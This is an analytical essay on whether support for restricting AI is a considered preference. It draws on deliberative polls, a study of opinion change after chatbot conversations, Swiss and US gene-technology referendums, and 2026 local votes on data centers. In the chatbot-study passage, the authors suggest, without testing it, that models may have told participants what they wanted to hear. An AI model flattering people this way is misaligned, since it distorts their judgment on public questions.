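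Deliberation changes opinions more when the issue is unfamiliar. In a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, which Cynthia Farrar and colleagues described in 2010, participants discussed a planned airport expansion and a proposal for towns to share tax revenue. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, and the researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions. Discussion changed opinions on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, far more than on the airport, which had been a local controversy for years.

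AI is somewhere between the two. Few voters name it as the country's biggest problem, but most have used it and have heard people argue about it. If New Haven is a guide, deliberation should change opinions on AI less in 2026 than it did in 2022, and it should change opinions on a local data center less than opinions on a law about superintelligence.

### Talking to an AI instead

Deliberative polls are expensive, so it would be useful if chatbots could provide the same benefit. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models move opinion in the same direction as these polls do. It used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Many of the proposals concerned chatbots, and some concerned taxes, voting or energy. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including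 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals and the rest chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the participants who had one said it changed their views.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after these conversations with the average change in the original deliberative poll. Proposals that gained support among people who deliberated generally also gained support among people who talked to an AI. A match this close would arise by chance only one or two times in 100. The travel group showed no sign of a match, so simply using a chatbot did not produce it. The six models had similar effects, even though people liked some much better than others.

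In the original polls, deliberation shrank the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Conversations with AI did not shrink it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have produced answers that people wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to give, but they did not test this.

The match in direction could come from shared information rather than good reasoning. Models learn from the kind of mainstream expert writing that goes into briefings, so both may give people much the same information. If the briefing left something out, the model might well leave it out too, and the results would still match.

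None of the proposals asked whether companies should build more powerful AI. That question would raise an extra reason for doubt, because the company that trains the chatbot would have to stop work if the public decided on a pause. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. A human moderator can also have opinions, but participants in a deliberative poll are with many other people who can disagree.

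### The missing deliberation on a pause

None of the deliberations described here asked participants to choose between pausing AI development, banning superintelligence and letting development continue, and there seems to be no published one that did. The Stanford lab's list, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, includes forums on chatbots, on agents and on using AI against false information in Taiwan. The lack of a deliberation on this choice is the biggest gap in the evidence on whether support for restricting AI is a considered preference. Polls have measured that support many times, and deliberative forums, the method best suited to testing it, have existed for decades.

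*Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the method for finding out what the public thinks about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most tasks. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (Landemore, 2026), proposed an assembly with members from all over the world, independent of governments and AI companies. They argue that the companies and countries in the AI race would each prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead, but can't trust one another to slow down. In their view, outside inspectors could check compliance with an agreement, but the parties would also need a witness they all believed.

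A citizens' assembly could not settle every question that bears on a pause. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates questions about what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which suit ordinary citizens, from the diagnosis of technical incidents, which needs specialists and often has to happen fast. Specialists should judge whether a given model could escape human control, but the decision to pause depends on how sure they must be before a company may build it, and everyone should have a say in that.

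A useful deliberative poll on restricting AI development would let people rank several policies, including mandatory standards, a temporary pause, a ban and no new rules, and would include information on the possible drawbacks of each. One control group could receive the briefing without the discussion, to show how much of any change in opinion came from talking to other people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a poll of more than 700 Californians, had one control group that watched the briefing video and another that did not.

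The existing cases don't predict how a deliberative poll on an AI pause would turn out. Norwegians warmed to AI when they discussed what it could do for a refugee or a patient on sick leave, Americans turned against unregulated AI glasses when they thought about bystanders, and British groups grew more worried about GM crops the more they looked into them. In each case opinion seems to have depended on which people or dangers the discussion made vivid, so the poll's result could depend heavily on who wrote the briefing.

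## How referendum campaigns changed opinion on gene technology

A deliberative poll gives a few hundred people balanced information and time to discuss it. A referendum campaign reaches a whole electorate, but nobody ensures that the information people hear is balanced, and one side may have five times as much money as the other. A campaign still tests people's preferences more rigorously than a survey question does. Voters in Switzerland and the US have gone through such campaigns over limits on gene technology.

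### What a campaign adds to a poll

Swiss voters have months to consider a proposal, while someone answering a poll may have heard of it only seconds earlier. The government sends every voter a booklet that explains the proposal, parties and trade associations recommend how to vote, and campaigners buy advertisements.

Few voters read the proposal closely, so many rely on cues from people they trust or distrust. In 1988 Californians faced five rival insurance measures, and the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the measures, but knew what the insurance industry wanted, voted much like those who knew a lot. A cue can substitute for knowledge, as long as voters know who is giving it and what that person or company stands to gain.

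A binding result also gives companies that could lose a market, and parties that could lose a fight, a good reason to spend money on changing people's minds. Rational ignorance still applies to individual voters, but during the campaign they hear objections that no pollster would have read to them.

People who remain unsure tend to vote no. *Demanding Choices* (1998), Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan's study of ballot measures in American states, describes this as a sensible response to doubt, because a no vote usually leaves things as they are. Opponents also have an easier job than supporters, because they need only find one clause that worries people, while supporters must defend them all.

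Suppose an initiative contains three bans, and 70% of voters like each one. If liking one ban had nothing to do with liking another, only 34% would like all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In reality, voters who like one ban are more likely to like the others, so the true figure would be higher, but a package can fail even though each part is popular.

Doubt helps the side that opposes change. In a vote on whether to pause AI, it would help the companies that want to keep developing it. If a country had already banned superintelligence and held a vote on lifting the ban, doubt would help the side that wanted to keep it.

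### Seven Swiss votes

Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a vote on changing the constitution. Such a proposal, called a popular initiative, passes only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons (the country's member states) approve it. Citizens can also force a vote on a law that parliament has passed.

| Year | Question | Government's advice | Yes | Turnout |
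|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Constitutional limits on human gene and reproductive technology | Yes | 73.8% | 39% |
| 1998 | Gene-protection initiative: ban modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and patents on modified animals and plants | No | 33.3% | 41% |
| 2000 | Ban fertilization outside the body and the use of donated eggs or sperm | No | 28.2% | 42% |
| 2004 | Law allowing research on embryonic stem cells, with restrictions | Yes | 66.4% | 37% |
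| 2005 | Five-year moratorium on GM plants and animals in farming | No | 55.7% | 42% |
| 2015 | Constitutional change to make genetic testing of embryos possible | Yes | 61.9% | 44% |
| 2016 | Law allowing that testing | Yes | 62.4% | About 47% |

A yes vote meant tighter limits in 1992, 1998, 2000 and 2005, and looser ones in 2015 and 2016. The 2004 stem cell law tightened some limits and loosened others. Scientists could obtain stem cells only from embryos up to seven days old, and cloning for therapy stayed illegal, according to Times Higher Education's *Swiss say 'yes' to stem cell research* (2004). DW's *Swiss Approve Stem Cell Research* (2004) reports that anti-abortion and religious groups had forced the vote.

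Turnout never reached half the electorate, so the results show only what voters wanted. Nonvoters may have weaker views. In the survey after the 2005 vote, 45% of nonvoters could not say what the initiative was about or gave no answer, compared with 13% of voters.

### How the 1998 initiative lost

In early 1996, more than 70% of Swiss people with an opinion on gene technology rejected it. Two years later, the initiative seemed to have a good chance of passing. Days before the vote, Times Higher Education's *Swiss take genes to the polls* (1998) reported that the two sides were roughly level in the polls, with many people undecided. Two-thirds of voters then rejected the initiative.

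Undecided voters could account for most of that result. If a poll had found 35% in favor, 35% against and 30% undecided, and every undecided voter had then voted no, the no side would have won 65% of the vote. They probably didn't all vote no, but the example shows how a landslide can follow a tied poll without any supporters changing sides.

Many people did change their minds, however. The research institute GfS asked 1,000 citizens the same questions in October 1997 and again in the two weeks after the vote (Longchamp, Bieri and colleagues, 1998, *Technischer Bericht zur VOX-Anaylse Nr. 63 vom 7. Juni 1998*).

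| View | October 1997 | June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to favor gene technology | 29% | 51% |
| Tends to oppose gene technology | 46% | 33% |
| Would ban it completely | 19% | 12% |
| Favors its use in medicine | 56% | 77% |
| Opposes its use in farming | 62% | 52% |
| Opposes its use on animals | 76% | 59% |
| Would not eat GM food | 60% | 49% |

Answers to every question became more favorable to gene technology. In the institute's other surveys, favorable views began rising steadily in February 1998, as the campaign intensified. But Longchamp and colleagues think that knowing the outcome made people's general attitudes still more favorable, so the table probably overstates the campaign's own effect.

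Even after the campaign, most people opposed using gene technology on animals, which the initiative would have banned. Among those who voted, 57% were opposed, according to *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998* (Hardmeier and Scheiwiller, 1998), one of the VOX surveys of Swiss citizens conducted after every national vote since 1977. But nearly half of these opponents of the technology voted no on the initiative. If they, about 27% of all voters, had voted yes, the initiative would have had roughly 61% of the vote.

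Potential medical benefits seem to have outweighed their objection. In the survey, 77% agreed that gene technology makes new ways of fighting AIDS, cancer and other diseases possible, and 8% disagreed, compared with 57% and 21% after the 1992 vote. When voters who had voted no gave their reasons in their own words, 30% mentioned research, 23% mentioned medicine or new treatments, and 22% mentioned the economy. Only 10% said they were simply in favor of gene technology.

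People who voted for an initiative that would have banned the release of modified organisms mostly wanted to protect nature. Of all citizens, 58% agreed that the risks of such releases were unforeseeable and uncontrollable, but 44% of the voters who agreed rejected the initiative. A pollster who asked only about the risks would have badly misjudged the vote.

The opponents campaigned hard on medicine, with advertisements that began more than a year before the vote and showed patients successfully treated with genetically engineered drugs. According to *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (Menzi, 2010), it was the most expensive referendum campaign in Switzerland up to then. A record 41% of citizens said they had used street posters as a source of information, almost double the average for earlier votes.

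The opponents also renamed the measure the "gene-ban initiative". When the VOX interviewers asked what the measure was about, 56% of those who answered described a ban of some kind, and 7% mentioned protection. Hardmeier and Scheiwiller count this as a success for the opponents' campaign. The new name was also accurate, because the initiative's main demands were three bans.

The advertisements about patients were less straightforward. The initiative would have stopped research on modified mice, which scientists use to study disease, but it did not prohibit making drugs such as insulin with modified microbes in sealed tanks. Fear for future research was therefore consistent with understanding the proposal, while a voter who feared that a relative would lose an existing drug had probably misunderstood it.

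Voters could also get some protection without the initiative. Parliament had rejected it but called for faster legislation on permits, liability, labels and an ethics commission. Of the citizens surveyed, 44% agreed that the authorities had already passed or planned enough laws to control gene technology, and 90% of the voters who agreed voted no. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey made a similar choice when they preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban.

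Voters got clearer cues from the side opposing the initiative than from the side backing it. The center-right parties and the drug industry were united against it, and only 8% of supporters of the Free Democrats, a pro-business party, voted for it. The Social Democrats recommended a yes vote, but two of their government ministers campaigned against the initiative, and 46% of the party's supporters voted for it. Even among members of environmental organizations, only 55% voted for it, and the sample was too small to be sure that this was a majority.

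After the vote, 56% of voters said they favored gene technology in general. Many of the others must have accepted a technology they disliked because they wanted something that came with it, so the result wasn't a vote of confidence in gene technology, as Menzi also points out.

### How the 2005 moratorium won

Seven years later, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on GM plants and animals in farming. The government opposed it, arguing in the official booklet, *Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (Bundesrat, 2005), that existing law already protected people, animals and the environment. The lower house of parliament had split evenly, and its president cast the deciding vote against the initiative. Even so, every canton approved it. It was only the fifteenth popular initiative to pass in Swiss history, according to *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten* (Menzi, 2010).

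The campaign changed little this time. A poll a month before the vote found 47% in favor, 36% against and 17% undecided (Swissinfo, *Swiss likely to approve both November votes*, 2005). If nobody else changed their mind, the undecided split almost evenly instead of moving mostly toward no, as they usually do.

In *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, Hirter and Linder (2005) studied the VOX survey from the moratorium vote and found that the campaign had a small effect. Just over half of voters, an unusually high share, had decided at least six weeks before the vote. Support among them was nearly 10 points higher than among those who decided later. Given the final result, this implies support of about 60% among early deciders and 51% among late deciders. The opponents' advertising may have won over some late deciders, or people who took longer to decide may have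 been less keen on the moratorium from the start.

Three-quarters of yes voters gave opposition to gene technology as a reason, but many of them expressed distrust or fear rather than outright rejection. More than half of yes voters said the technology was still too uncertain, and about a third said farming did not need it.

Hardly anyone defended GM crops. Of those who voted against the moratorium, 69% worried about research, although the moratorium covered farming, and only 6% said that gene technology was good for agriculture. The moratorium banned crops that no Swiss farmer had yet sown and that few people seemed to want.

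Many people who voted against the pause accepted the main argument for it. In a survey, 55% of no voters and 87% of yes voters agreed that a pause for thought made sense because many questions were still open. Some may have agreed only because people tend to agree with survey statements, but most voters in the same survey rejected the statement that no further rules on gene technology were needed.

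Voters were less clear about what the moratorium covered. When asked to describe it, 68% mentioned a ban on gene technology without limiting it to farming, and only about a third knew that it applied just to Swiss agriculture. Some of the 68% may have been using shorthand, since most of them correctly added that the ban would last five years. But if many really expected a general ban, the moratorium's narrow scope can't be the reason they accepted it.

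Some people voted the wrong way. About 13% of no voters explained their vote by saying they were against gene technology, which was a reason to vote yes. They agreed with the arguments for the moratorium as often as yes voters did, so Hirter and Linder conclude that they had misunderstood the ballot. If all of them had voted as they meant to, support would have been about 61% instead of 56%, so the result of a binding vote, like that of a poll, can differ from what people want.

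The farmers' union had opposed the 1998 initiative after a long internal dispute between conventional and organic farmers, but it campaigned for the moratorium, partly because it hoped food grown without gene technology would sell better. Parliament has since extended the moratorium several times.

### Medicine, farming and visible benefits

These votes suggest that voters reject broad bans that affect medicine and research, but accept narrow, temporary limits on farming when they see little benefit in what they are giving up. Most of the results fit this hypothesis. In 2000, 72% voted against a proposal that would have ended test-tube fertilization, which many couples were already using. The votes of 2004, 2015 and 2016 all favored medical uses.

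The 1992 vote is an exception, because voters approved a permanent limit on medicine and research. The new constitutional article banned changes to the genes of human eggs, sperm and embryos. But no clinic was offering such treatment, so nobody could point to a patient who would lose it. People seem to object more to losing a benefit they can already picture than to limits on medicine in general.

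The best evidence for this comes from comparing how the same places voted in 1998 and 2005.

| Canton | Yes in 1998 (broad bans) | Yes in 2005 (farming moratorium) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaud (French-speaking) | 16.8% | 62.6% |
| Geneva (French-speaking) | 23.0% | 64.7% |
| Jura (French-speaking) | 27.5% | 75.9% |
| Zurich (German-speaking) | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| Aargau (German-speaking) | 34.2% | 50.3% |

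French-speaking cantons were the most opposed to a limit on gene technology in 1998 and the most in favor of one in 2005. If people had been voting on whether they liked gene technology, these cantons should still have been among the most opposed in 2005. Hardmeier and Scheiwiller found that French speakers in 1998 were especially receptive to the claim that gene technology was a key to future progress. That claim was less persuasive when the vote was about farming. However, opinion may also have changed in seven years, and GM crops had become a major controversy in neighboring France.

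Other explanations fit the seven results almost as well. Voters followed the government's advice every time except in 2005. The farmers' union may have decided the result that year. Farmers often defeat environmental initiatives, according to Swissinfo's *Vote analysis* of a failed proposal to protect biodiversity. The opponents also ran a much less intense campaign in 2005 than in 1998.

Halbheer, Niggli and Schmutzler analyzed Swiss votes on environmental policy and found that proposals win more support if they don't directly restrict what people can consume. The moratorium met this condition, because shops could still sell imported GM food. Halbheer and colleagues also found that proposals do better with the backing of the largest business association, which the moratorium did not have.

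The Swiss voted only once on farming, which is too little evidence to tell which of these explanations matters most. But their votes show that the same electorate can reject one limit on a technology by two to one and later approve another.

A pause on AI would leave existing chatbots in use, much as the moratorium left Swiss farmers with the crops they already grew. But companies present more powerful AI as a route to new treatments, and opponents of a pause could feature patients in their advertisements, as opponents of the 1998 initiative did. Verasight's poll doesn't show how many Americans would still favor a pause after a year of such advertising.

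### American votes on food labels

In the US, the best-known campaigns were about labeling GM food, a far weaker limit than a ban because companies can still sell the food. The first big vote was on California's Proposition 37 in 2012, and three other states voted in the next two years.

| Measure | Polls before the vote (yes–no) | Final yes | Spending against | Spending in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
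| California, 2012 | 61–25 in September, 44–42 in October | 48.6% | About $46 million | About $9 million |
| Washington, 2013 | 66–21 in September, 46–42 in October | 48.9% | About $22 million | About $8 million |
| Oregon, 2014 | 49–44 in October | Just under 50% | About $21 million | Under $10 million |
| Colorado, 2014 | 30–49 in September | 34.5% | About $17 million | About $1 million |

In California and Washington, most of the drop in support came before the last two weeks. Among Californians who had an opinion, support fell from 71% to 51% between the two polls, then by only two or three points by election day. In Washington it fell from 76% to 52%, then to 49%. Last-minute no votes from uncertain people can therefore explain only a small part of the change, and many who had said yes in September no longer did in October.

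The opponents' main argument was cost. In California they said the measure would add up to $400 a year to a family's food bill, a figure from a study they had paid for. Supporters replied that changing a label costs almost nothing. Opponents also attacked the exemptions for restaurant meals, alcohol and meat from animals that had eaten GM feed. The measure did contain these exemptions, and a person who wanted labels could reasonably have thought it was badly written.

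Some cues were misleading or hidden. One California advertisement presented a researcher from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, in a way that suggested the university opposed labels. Stanford objected and the campaign changed the advertisement. Washington State sued a trade association for hiding which food companies had paid for its campaign. The association named the companies shortly before the vote, and a court later fined it $18 million. If Lupia is right about cues, hiding the donors deprived less informed voters of one of the few things that could have helped them.

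Oregon's measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million, so even a small influence could have decided it. Colorado's was already far behind in a September poll. The opponents' spending could explain a fall from majority support there only if the measure had majority support before that poll.

Voters in two counties, however, approved restrictions on growing GM crops. In May 2014, 66% of voters in Jackson County, Oregon, approved a ban, although its opponents spent about twice as much as its supporters. Organic farmers there had feared that pollen from GM sugar beets would contaminate their seed. In November, about 51% of voters in Maui County, Hawaii, approved a moratorium that would last until a study had shown the crops to be safe. Its opponents, mainly seed companies, spent about $8 million, more than $150 for every vote cast. A federal judge later struck down the moratorium because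 state and federal law left the county no power to impose it.

Voters may have rejected a label but accepted a ban on growing genetically modified crops, a more severe measure, because of who would pay. Every shopper might have paid for labels. The Jackson County ban mainly cost a few growers, and their neighbors stood to gain from it. Maui fits this explanation less well, because seed companies employed many people in the county and warned that those jobs would be lost. The moratorium still passed, but only narrowly.

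### Checking survey answers against votes

Part of the gap between an early poll and the result may arise because people promise more in a survey than they would vote for, rather than because the campaign changed their minds. The economist Felix Schläpfer tested this in the canton of Zurich, which held a referendum on spending more to protect landscapes and historic buildings.

*Contingent valuation and real referendum behaviour* (Schläpfer, Roschewitz and Hanley, 2001) compared what people said they would pay for a hypothetical landscape program with how the same people voted in the real referendum. *Contingent Valuation and Collective Choice* (Schläpfer and Hanley, 2006) calculated what voters as a whole were willing to pay, using the official results and the way the tax burden would have been shared. The amount was a small fraction of what people had stated in the survey.

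Schläpfer and Hanley attribute the gap to the survey's hypothetical payments. But the voters had also been through a campaign, so this comparison can't separate the effect of real payments from the effect of hearing the opposing side. The comparison also concerns sums of money, which are hard to name on the spot. A person might name a figure that is far too high and still be right about whether they want the landscape protected.

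Surveys can also miss opposition because opponents keep quiet. Longchamp and colleagues report that surveys before and after Swiss votes measure the yes share more accurately than the no share, and they think this is because supporters of a proposal are more willing to state their position. The survey's no share was less than two percentage points below the official result on the widely discussed gene-protection initiative, but 12 points below it on a little-discussed police surveillance initiative voted on the same day.

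A cautious way to read a poll before a referendum is therefore to count everyone who doesn't say yes as a likely no. This would have worked quite well in California, where 44% said yes in October 2012 and 48.6% voted yes. It would have underestimated support for the Swiss moratorium. Even by this count, 67% favor a pause in Verasight's poll, so a pause would fail in a vote only if many of them changed their minds or stayed at home.

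Surveys after a vote have the opposite problem, since people like to have been on the winning side. Across 184 Swiss referendums between 1987 and 2007, respondents tended to give answers in line with the majority. In 1998, 32% of voters interviewed in the first week said they had supported the failed gene-protection initiative, compared with 37% in the second week. That difference could be chance, or the desire to side with the winners could have faded.

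### Did voters learn the costs, or did money create doubt?

Support for a limit often falls during a campaign. Voters may have learned what they would lose under the limit, which would make the result closer to a considered preference than the early polls were. Alternatively, the side with more money may have made people anxious about a proposal they still agreed with, so the early polls may be the better guide to their considered preferences.

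The Swiss vote of 1998 fits the first reading fairly well. Voters could name what they wanted to keep, and their reasons matched real consequences for research. They still disliked gene technology in animals, so the campaign hadn't simply talked them out of their values. In 2005 they approved a limit that had few drawbacks for them. If campaign spending had merely frightened them in 1998, they would probably have been harder to persuade to support a limit later.

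The American label votes fit the second reading better. The two sides disputed the main cost, and voters could not easily check it. In 2014 a study for Consumers Union, a group that supported labels, put the median cost at $2.30 per person per year. If that is roughly right, Californians who voted no to save $400 had learned something false. But Consumers Union paid for the study, so its estimate deserves the same caution as the opponents' $400 figure.

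Money can't be the whole explanation, given the results in Maui and Jackson County. High spending also doesn't show that voters were deceived. A company may spend millions to tell people about a real cost they might otherwise never have heard of. Supporters of a limit can mislead people too. In 1996, on the tenth anniversary of the Chernobyl disaster, advertisements for the gene-protection initiative compared gene technology with nuclear power.

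In a survey experiment before California's vote on Proposition 37, the economists Brandon McFadden and Jayson Lusk found that voters' support depended on how much they were told food prices would rise, and that seeing an opponents' advertisement reduced it. The response to price is consistent with voters weighing the cost, but it doesn't show that the price estimates they were given were accurate.

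Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people before, during and after a campaign and testing their knowledge each time. If voters changed their minds because they learned about the proposal, those who switched to no should have learned facts about it, and people who already knew those facts should have moved less. If the campaign changed votes by raising doubt, the switchers should know no more than before, or should believe false claims. Their answers should also depend on how many advertisements they saw, even when the advertisements contained no information new to them.

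Researchers could then correct the false claims for a random half of the people who had switched. Those who switched because of a real cost should stay at no, while those who relied on a false one should tend to return to yes. Researchers could also ask again a year later, since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. They could also compare the effects of Vermont's later labeling law with what opponents predicted.

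The VOX surveys can't do most of this, because they use a new sample after each vote. They record the reasons people give, and people may repeat a recent slogan because it comes to mind first. In 1998, 28% of no voters said they were against bans, which was the opponents' slogan but may also have been these voters' sincere view.

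## What the 2026 votes on data centers measured

Local votes on data centers are the closest thing AI has had to the referendums on gene technology. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states took the restrictive side on 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters had also taken the restrictive side in all six votes held earlier that year.

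### What the 40 results decided

Voters approved a restriction or a statement of opposition in 27 cases, and in 13 they rejected a proposal that would have helped or endorsed data centers.

| What voters did | Measures | Binding? | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Yes | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Yes | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Yes | Maine |
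| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Yes | Ohio |
| Required voter approval for some large projects | 2 | Yes | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Yes | Ohio |
| Approved a statement of opposition | 2 | No | Illinois |
| Defeated a statement of support | 7 | No | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Defeated a rezoning | 4 | Yes | Ohio |
| Refused to add data centers to the approved uses of a site | 1 | Yes | Nevada |
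| Defeated terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Yes | Ohio |

Only 20 of the 40 results banned or paused construction. Most of those were partial bans, which often apply only to large data centers. In Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, the limit is 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A much milder measure in Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. A resident who would welcome a data center on better terms could vote for that measure.

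Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, including all seven in Illinois. These resemble a poll with a very large sample, because voters knew that their answer would not by itself stop a data center. The other 31 were binding. Four of those came from Wilmington, Ohio, and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* shows that they concerned four pieces of land for the same $6 billion project. The 40 results therefore represent fewer than 40 separate decisions.

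The margins were large. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data center development, though some places were still counting when the article appeared. Earlier in the year, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by 2,710 to 1,371 to require their approval before the city creates large tax districts, which help pay for development. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent data center ban in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

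### Harwood and Clarksville

The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, which voted 325 to 105 against new review requirements for large industrial projects. Before approving a project, the city would have needed an independent review of technical information, at least one public hearing, and written findings supported by evidence, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building in Harwood.

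The headline on Greenwood's article is therefore misleading. The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure, saying it would be too expensive for such a small city and could affect other businesses. Someone who disliked data centers could have agreed with him and voted no.

Harwood is also one of the few places with a published account of the campaign against a restriction. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for mailers urging people to vote no. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, complained that the rewritten ballot summary made it sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. The 430 people who voted made up about half the town's population, counting children, so low turnout doesn't explain the result.

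A second exception followed on December 1, in Clarksville, Arkansas. The city council had authorized bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm, and residents collected 425 signatures against each of two ordinances to force a vote. Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds. Including Clarksville, the restrictive side has won 46 of 49 votes in 2026.

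McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, points out that Clarksville's measures concerned only the data center's financing, and that construction had begun earlier in the year. The ordinances also authorized an agreement for the companies to pay the city in place of taxes. Some voters may have feared that rejecting the measures would cost the city money without stopping the data center. The result doesn't show that residents were happy with how the city had handled the project. In July, Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026) described a tense town hall for which residents had submitted more than 80 questions. Only two of the six council members attended.

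In both Harwood and Clarksville, a developer had started building before the vote. Residents may see less point in a limit once construction is under way, or they may have begun to count on the income. Two towns are too few to establish this, but there will be a small test on December 15, when voters in Mandan, North Dakota, decide whether to ban data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. More than 700 residents signed the petition for the vote after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). Construction has not begun there, so the ban should pass if timing made the difference in the other two towns. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium a week before Mandan does.

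### Did support fall during the campaigns?

In the American votes on food labels, large early majorities shrank as opponents advertised. Testing whether this also happened with data centers would require polls from the same towns before and after the campaigns, and nobody seems to have published any. The nearest substitute is an October poll by Bowling Green State University, reported by Trapnell, in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. The next month, voters in Ohio communities approved 11 full or partial bans.

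National polls allow a rougher comparison. Ballots have no "not sure" option, so the poll figures here exclude people who took neither side. On that basis, opposition to a local data center was 71% in YouGov's poll that ended on June 1, 73% in Quinnipiac's and 81% in Annenberg's summer survey. The 77% of voters who took the restrictive side in November falls within that range. There seems to have been no drop close to the more than 20 points seen in California's food-label vote, although the towns that voted on data centers were not a random sample of the country.

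Opinion had probably hardened against data centers before the campaigns' final weeks. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby (Fortune, 2025). In a poll that UMass Amherst published in 2026, only 11% said they would support an AI data center in their community (Whalen, 2026). The real change was probably smaller than 33 points, because the questions differed and people who would tolerate a data center may not call that support.

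If support held up, that may be because residents had already heard the main arguments, which is why deliberation changed few minds about New Haven's airport. The Pew Research Center found that people who had heard more about data centers viewed them more negatively. This counts against the idea that opposition comes mainly from people who know nothing about the subject, though what people heard may have come mostly from critics.

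Voters in most places may also never have heard a strong case for the data center. Opponents of food labels spent tens of millions of dollars, but there seem to be no published spending totals for the data center campaigns. In Harwood, the restriction lost by three to one, and its supporters blamed the campaign against it. A majority won against little opposition is much weaker evidence of firm support than one won against a well-funded campaign.

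### Voting yes and voting no

Voters favored restriction both when it required a yes vote, as with the bans, and when it required a no vote, as with the seven statements of support for data centers. Neither a tendency to reject proposals when unsure nor a tendency to agree with whatever they read can explain the results as a whole. The bans should have struggled if unsure voters had rejected whatever was proposed, and the statements of support should have passed if people had agreed with whatever they read.

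The "no" votes are weaker evidence than they appear, however. Seven of the 13 defeats were non-binding, and the six binding ones came from only three places. Four were the rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, and the other two were in Ashville, Ohio, and Boulder City, Nevada.

Voters may also have had a different status quo in mind from the legal one. A ban changes the law but leaves a proposed site as it is. Someone who lives next to the site would see the data center as the change, whether it takes a yes or a no vote to stop it. A vote on pausing AI could go either way for the same reason. Voters who saw a pause as keeping AI as it is might find it reassuring, while those who saw it as a sweeping new law might vote no out of caution.

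### What people objected to

Residents and organizers gave mostly local reasons. Whalen lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Jamil Davis, an organizer who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time. Davis also called the choice of sites an environmental justice issue, because he believes companies choose mainly Black and marginalized communities.

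In Harwood, secrecy was itself a grievance. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reports that the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025, and that Swartz says residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. The company says it held town halls and many other conversations with residents. Swartz also worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site. Neither complaint is specific to AI, since a community could have both about a chemical plant.

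Both sides made arguments about money. Supporters of data centers promised jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Voters in Port Washington and Perry chose more control over public financial support for developers, which suggests that some residents doubted they were getting a good deal.

Of these accounts, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) comes closest to mentioning AI itself. It lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns, alongside electricity costs, land use and local control. But voters with that concern could think either that AI is advancing too fast or that companies are putting up too many buildings.

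Surveys have not separated these motives well. *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 10,548 adults, taken in July and August, in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. In the same survey, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, half said they were mostly bad for household energy costs, and 49% said they were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life. These figures show that several objections are common, but not which one would decide a person's vote, and they do not measure people's views of AI.

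According to Whalen, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll said that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the poll grouped the two together, a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence could both have given that answer.

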